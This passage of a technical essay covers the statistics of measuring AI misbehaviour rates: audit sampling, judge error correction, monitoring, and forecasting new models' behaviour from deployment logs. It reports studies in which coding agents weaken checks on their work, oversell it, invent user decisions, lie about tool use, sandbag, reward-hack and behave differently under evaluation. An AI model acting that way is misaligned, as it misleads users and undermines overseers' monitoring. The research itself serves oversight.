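The distortion can grow if reviewers use past findings to decide where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in software that sends police to districts based on past crime records. Officers discover crimes only where they patrol, and each discovery makes the software more likely to send them back.

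Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Every day, someone draws a ball, returns it and sends an officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. For an AI company, the districts could be two products, A and B, and the officer could be a reviewer who reads one randomly chosen session from the selected product.

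Suppose both products have the same harm rate and the urn starts with one ball for each. The share of reviews that goes to A eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Chance in the early reviews determines where it settles, and later reviews don't correct it. If the urn starts with ten balls for each product, the share settles between 29% and 71% in 95% of cases.

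If the products differ, let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the true harm rates. The next ball to enter the urn is A's with probability

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}.$$

Suppose a reviewer chooses which product to review by drawing a ball from an urn, and adds a ball for that product whenever the review finds harm. A product with more balls is reviewed more often, so the reviewer tends to find more harm in it even if its harm rate is no higher. Ensign and colleagues show that with harm rates of 10% and 11%, the reviewer eventually reviews only the product with the 11% rate.

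"Eventually" can mean a very long time, however. Apart from chance fluctuations, $n_A$ grows in proportion to $n_B^{\lambda_A/\lambda_B}$. If the two products start with equal numbers of balls, the 11% product will hold 90% of them only after its own count has grown about 31-billion-fold. With rates of 10% and 20%, the 20% product's count needs to grow only 81-fold. In practice, early luck is therefore the more serious problem for two similar products, and the runaway effect matters when their rates are far apart.

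It also happens faster if the system forgets old records, since each new find then makes up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with crime data from Oakland, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. When the busiest district was paired with the second busiest, it should have received 56.7% of the visits, but within 1,000 simulated days the urn was sending almost every visit there.

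Reports from the public reduce the effect, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Suppose A's true harm rate is 20% and B's is 10%, so A should get two thirds of the reviews. If the urn counts user reports and harms found by reviewers equally, A's share of reviews settles at 73%, compared with 100% if it counts only the harms reviewers find. This assumes that users report harms in proportion to their true rates, which is doubtful for AI products for the reasons given earlier.

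To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose drawing a second ball after each find and recording the find only if the two colours differ. If a share $p$ of the balls are A's, the chance of adding a new ball is $p\lambda_A(1-p)$ for A and $(1-p)\lambda_B p$ for B. Both contain the factor $p(1-p)$, so new balls now arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A:\lambda_B$. In effect, a team that spends 90% of its reviews on A discards 90% of its finds from A and 10% of its finds from B.

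Ensign and colleagues note that this is a version of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from 1952, a form of inverse propensity weighting. Discarding incidents loses information, but the method works with software that accepts only a list of incidents. They used it to filter the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing program, and its predictions fluctuated around the correct shares in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the predictions had varied wildly.

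A company that records how many sessions it has read from each product can estimate each product's harm rate by dividing the number of harmful sessions found by the number read. This estimate still tends to be slightly too low when finding harm in a product leads to more reviews of it, as an earlier section showed, but the error shrinks if both products keep getting reviews. Dividing doesn't help if reviewers choose the suspicious sessions within each product.

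### A two-part audit

To estimate a harm rate for all traffic, a company can keep its targeted search and add a random sample of everything the search left out. Suppose a service's filters flag 1,000 of its one million sessions, and reviewers read all 1,000 and confirm harm in 400. They also read 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find harm in one.

| Sessions | Total | Read | Harms found | Estimated harms |
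|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 999,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 200 |

Each unflagged session that reviewers read stands for about 200 that they didn't, so the estimate is 600 harms, or 0.06% of sessions. Dividing the 401 harms they found by the 6,000 sessions they read would give 6.7%, more than a hundred times too high. Counting only the confirmed flags would give 0.04%, a third too low.

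A 95% interval for the number of harms runs from about 405 to 1,510. Finding one harm in 5,000 unflagged sessions is consistent with a rate among all unflagged sessions of 0.0005% to 0.11%. At the lower limit, the chance of finding at least one harm is 2.5%, and at the upper limit, the chance of finding no more than one is 2.5%. Multiplying these rates by the 999,000 unflagged sessions gives between 5 and about 1,110 missed harms, and adding the 400 confirmed harms gives the interval for the total.

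All the sampling error comes from the unflagged sessions, since reviewers read every flagged one. The estimate would have been 400 if they had found no harms in the random sample and 800 if they had found two. Reading 50,000 unflagged sessions and finding ten harms would narrow the interval to roughly 500 to 770. Reading a random half of the flagged sessions instead of all of them would add an error of only about 30 harms either way. A team that wants a better rate should move some of its reading from the flagged sessions to the unflagged ones, although it may have other reasons to read every flagged session, such as helping the users affected.

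The calculation depends on random selection from all unflagged sessions, including very long ones and those in languages the reviewers don't know. It also requires a sample size fixed in advance, unless the team uses a confidence sequence.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

Few companies will pay people to read 50,000 sessions when a judge can read a million. The judge's mistakes then affect the rate in two ways. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of harmful sessions it flags, and let $f$ be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions it flags. Its specificity is $1-f$. If the true harm rate is $h$, the judge flags a share

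$$q = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

of all sessions. Solving for $h$ gives the corrected rate:

$$h=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Hall and Thompson measured such error rates in October 2026 by rerunning METR's tests on MALT with five models as judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best judges detected nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task) and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). In METR's own tests a year earlier, the best judges detected 80% to 90% at the same false-positive rate.

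The next table shows what a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would report.

| True harm rate | Judge's raw rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% |

At a true rate of 20%, missed harms and false alarms cancel out. Below that, the raw rate is too high. With a true rate of 0.1%, a million sessions contain 1,000 harms. The judge catches 800 of them but also flags 49,950 harmless sessions, so its raw rate is about fifty times the true one. Developers often evaluate judges on test sets that resemble the last row. Sheahan found that stronger models made better judges, but the test included a higher share of problematic conversations than real traffic does. A judge that seems precise on such a set may raise mostly false alarms in deployment.

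In principle, the formula corrects this exactly: $(5.075\%-5\%)/75\% = 0.1\%$. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in $f$ has a large effect on the result. If the analyst uses 5% when the false-positive rate is really 5.1%, the corrected harm rate is 0.23%, and if the false-positive rate is really 4.9%, the corrected harm rate is negative.

Measuring $f$ that precisely takes more labels than the judge saves. To estimate a 0.1% harm rate with a relative standard error of 20%, the analyst would need to test the judge on about 2.1 million sessions that people had confirmed as harmless. Without a judge, people could get the same precision by reading 25,000 random sessions. With the 1,014 confirmed benign runs in MALT, the uncertainty in $f$ alone gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points.

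Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important. The first conclusion holds for behaviour that occurs in a tenth or a third of sessions. But if a harm occurs once in a thousand sessions, an auditor with a 5% false-positive rate can't measure how common it is.

The judge's sensitivity is also uncertain. METR produced its sandbagging examples mostly by instructing a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to underperform and then removing mentions of the instruction from its reasoning. It warns that these examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript. If a judge catches only 40% of real cases and the analyst assumes 80%, the corrected rate will be less than half the true one. Some judges also refuse to label logs, as Fable 5 and Opus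 5 did when Hall and Thompson tried to test them. If a judge refused only the most alarming sessions, the audit itself would have the selective labels problem described earlier.

### A few human labels and many cheap ones

Instead of measuring the judge's error rates separately, a company can have people label a small random sample of the traffic it wants to measure and let the judge label the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build a monitor on this idea. Let $J$ be the judge's label for a session and $Y$ the human one. The estimate is

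$$\hat h=\underbrace{\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}J_j}_{\text{judge only}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-\eta J_i\bigr)}_{\text{human and judge}},$$

where $N$ sessions have only the judge's label, $n$ have both, and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. The judge's average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out on average and leaves the true harm rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is, just as a poor prediction didn't bias the augmented estimator. The company can adjust $\eta$ as it goes, provided that it uses only earlier data.

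A bad judge can still make the estimate noisier. Take the same judge, one million sessions with 1,000 harms, and 5,000 human labels.

| Use of the 5,000 human labels | Standard error (harms) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no judge | 447 |
| Combined with the judge, $\eta=1$ | about 3,100 |
| Combined with the judge, best $\eta$ (0.016) | 445 |
| Two-part audit of the judge's flags | 284 |

Full reliance on the judge makes the standard error seven times as large, because the human sample has to correct for tens of thousands of false alarms. The best $\eta$ gives the judge almost no weight and barely improves the estimate. For behaviour that occurs in 30% of sessions, the best $\eta$ would cut the variance by 59%, about as much as collecting two and a half times as many human labels.

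The last row uses the judge to choose which sessions people read. Reviewers label about 1,570 randomly chosen sessions that the judge flags and 3,430 randomly chosen sessions that it doesn't, then scale up the results as in the earlier audit. For this judge and this harm rate, this also improves precision as much as collecting about two and a half times as many labels would. So a judge that is nearly useless for averaging can still help choose which sessions people read, provided the company also reviews a random sample of the sessions it doesn't flag.

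Zhang and colleagues use their estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. Their monitor tracks a lower limit on the average error rate since launch, and raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the highest plausible error rate under normal conditions by a set tolerance. The limit comes from a confidence sequence, so the guarantee on false alarms holds even if the limit is checked constantly. In most of the experiments, the guarantee capped the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 25%, which is high for a monitor that might stop a deployment.

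In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, which the researchers made harder from step 200. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. A monitor that received one correct label and 15 labels from another model at each step raised its alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the correct labels did so at about step 530. In a test with images, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600, and the two monitors raised their alarms at about steps 760 and 800, respectively. A monitor with no correct labels never raised an alarm.

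The gain depended on the labelling model. With the weakest labeller and $\eta$ fixed at 1, the average alarm came at step 528, hardly earlier than with correct labels alone. Adjusting $\eta$ brought it forward to step 509. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller and an adjusted $\eta$, it came at step 450, which shortens the delay after the crossing by about a third. These errors were common, though, and the calculation above suggests much smaller gains for rare harms.

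### When to buy the next label

A monitor can also vary how many human labels it requests. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks how quickly a monitor can detect a rise in risk if it may label only a share $b$ of sessions under normal conditions. A monitor that checks every hundredth session and has just checked one must let 99 more go by before it can learn anything. Cao proves that no cleverer schedule avoids this wait if it depends only on the labels seen so far. In the worst case, the delay in sessions is at least about

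$$\frac{\log A}{r\log\frac{r}{\tau}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}}+\frac{1}{b}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the highest acceptable harm rate and $r$ is the new rate. The chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ sessions is at most $m/A$. The first term is the number of labels needed as evidence, and its denominator is the rate at which the wealth of the gambler from the previous section grows under the best stake. The second term is the wait for the next label.

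For rare harms, collecting the evidence takes far longer than the wait. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, the rate rises to 0.2%, and the company accepts at most a 1% chance of a false alarm per million sessions. The first term is then about 48,000 labels, while $1/b$ is only 100 sessions at a 1% budget. A monitor that kept labelling 1% of sessions would need 4.8 million sessions to collect that many labels, so it has to label much more once something looks wrong.

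A monitor can use changes in inputs to decide when to label more intensively, because it sees every request, labelled or not. But a change in inputs isn't evidence of harm. Cao trained a model on census data from California to predict income and applied it elsewhere. The inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao's method starts intensive labelling when inputs are unusual, and raises an alarm only on the basis of the labels.

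The input trigger worked well when harmful changes also altered the inputs. On two census tasks with budgets of 0.2% to 1%, the best of three schedules that used only past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long on average to detect the change. The input trigger did badly when the error rate rose but the inputs stayed the same. With a 0.2% budget on one task, it failed to detect the change within 200,000 sessions in all 500 runs. A schedule based on labels missed the change in 2 runs, and a hybrid of the two methods missed it in 49.

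An AI service would face both situations. An influx of many new users changes the requests, but a new model version can change the harm rate even if the requests stay the same. The hybrid is therefore safer, but it can be expensive. After the harmless shift to DC, the input trigger sent more than 99.7% of cases for labelling, because the budget limits labelling only under normal conditions. A company that can't pay for that would need to cap labelling and accept slower detection whenever its traffic changed.

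### Two collections of coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) avoids the bias of targeted search by running judges over whole collections of sessions. Transluce, which makes tools for analysing AI agents, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and its own staff's work. It looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. In one session, a faulty tool returned sixteen empty replies to questions meant for the user. The agent invented an answer to each and saved these answers as the user's decisions.

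Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric, which the team refined on 100 random sessions and a small set labelled by hand. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

| | SWE-chat, any | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, any | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
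| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The near-zero rates in Transluce's own sessions are some evidence that the judge seldom raises severe false alarms. A judge with a 5% false-positive rate would have reported a rate of about 5% in those sessions. It might still make more mistakes on SWE-chat, where the projects and instructions differ. Missed cases are harder to assess. The second model checked only severe verdicts, so it could remove cases but not add any, and the rubric required the judge to treat doubtful cases as not severe. Transluce also found that omissions were hard to detect, such as an agent failing to mention that it had skipped a required review. The severe rates may therefore be too low.

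A larger problem is that the 1.9% rate depends on which users and sessions are counted. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total, and without those cases the rate would be about 1.1%. That user's projects had explicit review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break, while many other sessions had no checks to evade. The rate should be calculated only over sessions with some check in place, which would make it higher than 1.9%. Because so many cases came from one user, an interval that treats the sessions as independent is also too narrow for predicting what a different group of users would see.

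Neither collection gives a rate for coding agents in general. If a company's developers work like Transluce's staff, severe cases may be very rare, but if they work like the people in SWE-chat, one session in fifty may contain severe monitor evasion. Reading more sessions from either collection wouldn't show which group the company's developers resemble.

Transluce also reports rates by model but warns against comparing them. On SWE-chat, the judge found overselling in 62% of Haiku 4.5's 37 sessions, 35% of Opus 4.6's 3,741 and 17% of Opus 4.7's 46. The apparent improvement relies on small samples for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The order is different for monitor evasion, where Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 6%. Users chose which model to give each task, so the rates reflect the tasks and the users' rules as well as the models, and there are no logged propensities to correct for this. Transluce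 suggests replaying the same tasks with each model instead.

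## Using one model's logs to predict the next model's misbehaviour

Replaying logged requests also lets a developer study a model that has no users yet, which reweighting can't do. The developer gives each request to the new model, and a judge grades the reply, which no user sees.

Predicting a new model's misbehaviour from an old model's logs is simplest for the first message of a conversation, which the user wrote alone. By the second message, the log includes a reply from the old model and the user's reaction to it. Suppose the new model makes a false claim in 1% of its second replies if the first reply cited an invented source, and in 0.1% otherwise. The old model invents a source in 10% of first replies, and the new one in 2%. If the new model regenerated the second replies in the old log, its false-claim rate would be 0.19%, but in its own conversations the rate would be about 0.12%.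 If the new model invented sources more often than the old one, the forecast would be too low.

### From old conversations to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this method, called deployment simulation. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, Y. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including it (the "prefix") and discard the rest. The candidate model, X, then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the live service.

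An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers then freeze a grading prompt for each kind and use the share of replies that the judge flags as the forecast. If the company releases X, the researchers run the same judge on X's real traffic and compare the two rates.

Let $r(X\to Y)$ be model X's misbehaviour rate when it continues prefixes from model Y's log, and $r(X)$ its rate in its own deployment. The forecast uses $r(X\to Y)$ to estimate $r(X)$. Both are rates per reply, and a conversation with 50 user messages has 50 chances to enter the sample. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies therefore doesn't give the share of users who will encounter a case.

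The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each had a predecessor in the data, which gave 60 forecasts, one for each of these three models in each of 20 categories. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task, and signs that the model believes it is being tested. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge.

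Williams and colleagues left out a lot of traffic:

- users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement
- Temporary Chats and employees' conversations
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming interface and the coding agent Codex
- conversations with attached files
- models outside the "Thinking" line

The forecasts apply only to the traffic that was not excluded. Some harms may be more common in the excluded traffic, since a coding agent can delete files and people may choose a Temporary Chat for sensitive questions.

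### Direction and size

Williams and colleagues first compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test set built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports Challenging Prompts results in its system cards, but the test set covers only nine of the content categories. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall.

| Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
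|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold (13) | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| The same, without extremism (10) | 9 | 7 |
| All changes (27) | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Extremism accounts for half of the test set's misses in the first row. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test set predicted no change three times. The first row also depends on knowing which rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, which a developer learns only after release. The last row is closer to what a developer could expect beforehand, and the simulation's lead is smaller there.

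Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, mostly because common misbehaviour stayed common and rare misbehaviour stayed rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's recorded rates. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5-fold on that release.

Some categories show how differently the two can behave. The rates are cases per 100,000 replies.

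| Category | GPT-5.2, recorded | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless questions) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, an increase the old rate couldn't have predicted. But it underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web ("calculator hacking"). In 200,000 replies, the forecast rate would give about three cases and the recorded rate about 70, so chance can't explain the gap.

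To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr],$$

where $K$ is the number of cases later recorded in $N$ replies. A lower score means that the forecast made the recorded count more probable. The simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test gave no support for an overall advantage (p = 0.66). It lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and lost more on calculator hacking.

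The simulation had a smaller error than repeating the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. This split partly follows from how the groups are defined, because repeating the old rate must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less in the second.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's recorded rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose. A developer that relaxed its safeguards because of those three forecasts would have done so as these problems became more common.

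Comparing simulated rates for the two models can prevent some of these mistakes. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6, well below the 56.0 recorded in real use, so the simulation already underestimated that category. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which suggests almost no change. Williams and colleagues used such pairs to predict whether a rate would rise or fall. The comparison cancels any error that affects both models equally. It can also be used to forecast the rate itself. Multiplying the recorded 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of 54.4, much closer to the eventual 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 was. But across the nine content categories, this adjustment reduces the typical error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

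The timing of the forecasts also affects how much weight they deserve. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team filed predictions in March 2026, improved the simulation after release and filed new predictions in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the baselines. The March predictions, the only ones made before release, didn't clearly beat either baseline. The p-value for beating Challenging Prompts on size was 0.13 in March, 0.006 in April and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues don't treat the final figure as confirmatory.

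The search for new misbehaviour has had only one positive test. A retrospective run indicated that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new. In about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies should appear about 20 times, and the chance of fewer than ten cases is about 0.5%. But this rules out new behaviour at that rate only if the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times, and detecting one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that it does.

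### Old prefixes and an imperfect environment

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can fail because GPT-5.2's conversations differ from GPT-5.4's, or because the simulated service differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release by having GPT-5.4 also continue prefixes from its own conversations:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{old prefixes}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

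In the first fraction, the model and the simulated environment stay the same and only the prefixes change. In the second, GPT-5.4 continues its own conversations, so any difference from the real rate comes from the simulated environment or from chance. The two errors can offset each other. For example, if old prefixes double the rate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will match the real rate despite both errors.

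The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software the live service used.

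This is encouraging, because a developer can improve an environment before release but can't obtain the new model's conversations by then. It can also test the environment in advance by running the old model on the old model's log and comparing the result with the recorded rate. But the finding about old prefixes comes from two closely related versions of one product, and GPT-5.4's conversations came from its second and third weeks. The prefix error could be much larger for a model that people used for quite different work, or learned to use differently over several months.

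In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within a deployment than between deployments, although changes to OpenAI's system prompts (standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to copy. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. For about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses instead. GPT-5.4 had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

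Another model based on GPT-5.4 tested the simulator's realism by trying to pick the real continuation from pairs of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the test used only sessions with complete records of the code, and continuations that one model can't tell from real ones can still give the wrong misbehaviour rate. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates on its own sessions were close to its real rates.

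Another advantage of using real conversations is that models seldom treat them as tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of conventional tests as evaluations.

A model can look less safe in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied succeeded less often in agent safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't correct a conventional test score by assuming that models behave better when they know they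 are being tested.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can replay public chat logs in place of OpenAI's private ones, which they can't access. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the judged rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with real ChatGPT rates in 19 categories.

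The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in deployment, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote the original messages.

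Results were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was complete. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. This figure can't be on the same scale as their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. Raw ratios become very large when one of the rates is close to zero, which may explain the difference. A likelihood-based score, which handles rare cases better, was also significantly worse for the six categories. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where few conversations involve agents, so the results are even weaker evidence about Codex.

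An outsider could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common and which are rare. It is less useful for comparing models, since it identified the better of two in only 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Its estimates are off by about threefold, so they can't reliably show that a rate has doubled. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the models with ChatGPT's full safeguards, which an outsider using the API might not have.

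Anyone can take prompts from public conversations and give them to different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

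Petri targets serious misconduct such as deception and resistance to oversight, while 3% of the WildChat conversations were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, may drive both rankings. OpenAI's judge may also be biased towards OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was an OpenAI model too. Nobody has checked the other companies' rates against their real traffic, so the ranking can't be treated as a forecast of how often their users encounter misbehaviour.

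### When a forecast agrees with the judge but misses the harm

The check after release uses the same judge as the forecast, so it can't reveal the judge's errors. If the judge catches half of all cases both times, a forecast of 50 per 100,000 can match the recorded rate while the true rate is 100. False alarms can also hide a change in the true rate. If the judge wrongly flags 50 harmless replies per 100,000 and the true rate doubles from 10 to 20, the judged rate rises only from 60 to 70, so a forecast that repeated the old rate would look good. Only random samples labelled by people would reveal either problem. Some categories also depend on a model's written reasoning, so the judge would miss a larger share of those cases if a new model's reasoning revealed less of its intent.

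Release decisions limit the evidence further. If a developer withholds a model because its forecast is bad, the forecast can never be compared with a real rate. If it fixes the problem and then releases the model, the recorded rate will be lower than the forecast, even if the forecast was right. OpenAI has used the method to guide fixes and release decisions, so anyone who later compares its forecasts with real rates will need to record what the company changed in response.

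Each simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments on chat, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but this may not hold for agents. An agent that takes 1,000 actions per session, each with a one in 100,000 chance of harm, causes harm in about 1% of sessions. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but a persistent agent may keep looking for a way around an obstacle where its predecessor gave up. The old log then contains no prefix from the point where the new agent does damage.

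In 2026, OpenAI paused limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks after it failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests from these failures and adding a monitor that examined whole sessions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside monitoring during training and internal use, and lists fixed tests and adversarial audits as separate methods.

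Some harms develop over many sessions. A user may come to depend on a chatbot over several months, even if a judge would not flag any single reply. Predicting such a harm would require simulating the user as well as the model. The alternative is to follow consenting users after release, when some of the harm may already have occurred.

### Sampling very rare failures

The sample can also be too small to include rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI puts the method's practical limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky prefixes more often and reweighting the results to correct for this.

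*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates on risky answers to a single prompt. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare failure, then copies some from small groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from large groups that seem harmless. Each copy has a weight so that copying doesn't inflate the estimate.

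In a sample of 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, 96 might look harmless and four risky. The method might then generate 50 continuations from each group. The 50 from the harmless-looking group share its total weight of 0.96, and the 50 from the risky-looking group share its 0.04, so each continuation in the risky group has a weight of 0.0008. If five of these and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. If that were the true rate, 100 ordinary answers would contain no failure two thirds of the time.

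To see why the estimate is unbiased, let an unfinished answer have weight $w$ in a group with total weight $W$. The method draws $n$ copies from the group, choosing this answer with probability $w/W$ each time, and gives every copy a weight of $W/n$. The expected total weight of its copies is

$$n\cdot\frac{w}{W}\cdot\frac{W}{n}=w,$$

which is the weight it started with. This holds however badly the method groups the answers, but bad groups make the estimate noisier.

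In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation of a children's story with probability 0.00124%. Liu and colleagues used 14,336 samples in each run. Their best version grouped early text by the model's internal activity and later text by a toxicity score. Its average estimate over 40 runs was 0.00129%, and it was about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many answers. The spread between runs was still larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run could be badly wrong. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than ordinary sampling, and random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

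Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, on harmful requests. For a prompt about illegal goods, the average estimate was 0.31%, compared with 0.25% from 10,000 ordinary answers. Those answers would contain only about 25 failures, so the 0.25% figure is uncertain by about a fifth. This failure is also far more common than those deployment simulation misses.

If a company changes its definition of harm, an analyst using this method can apply the new definition to the same weighted answers and still get an unbiased estimate, because every continuation comes from the original model. Two rival methods instead steer the model towards the original kind of failure. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of toxicity, those two methods underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while the best versions of the researchers' own method stayed within a few per cent of it.

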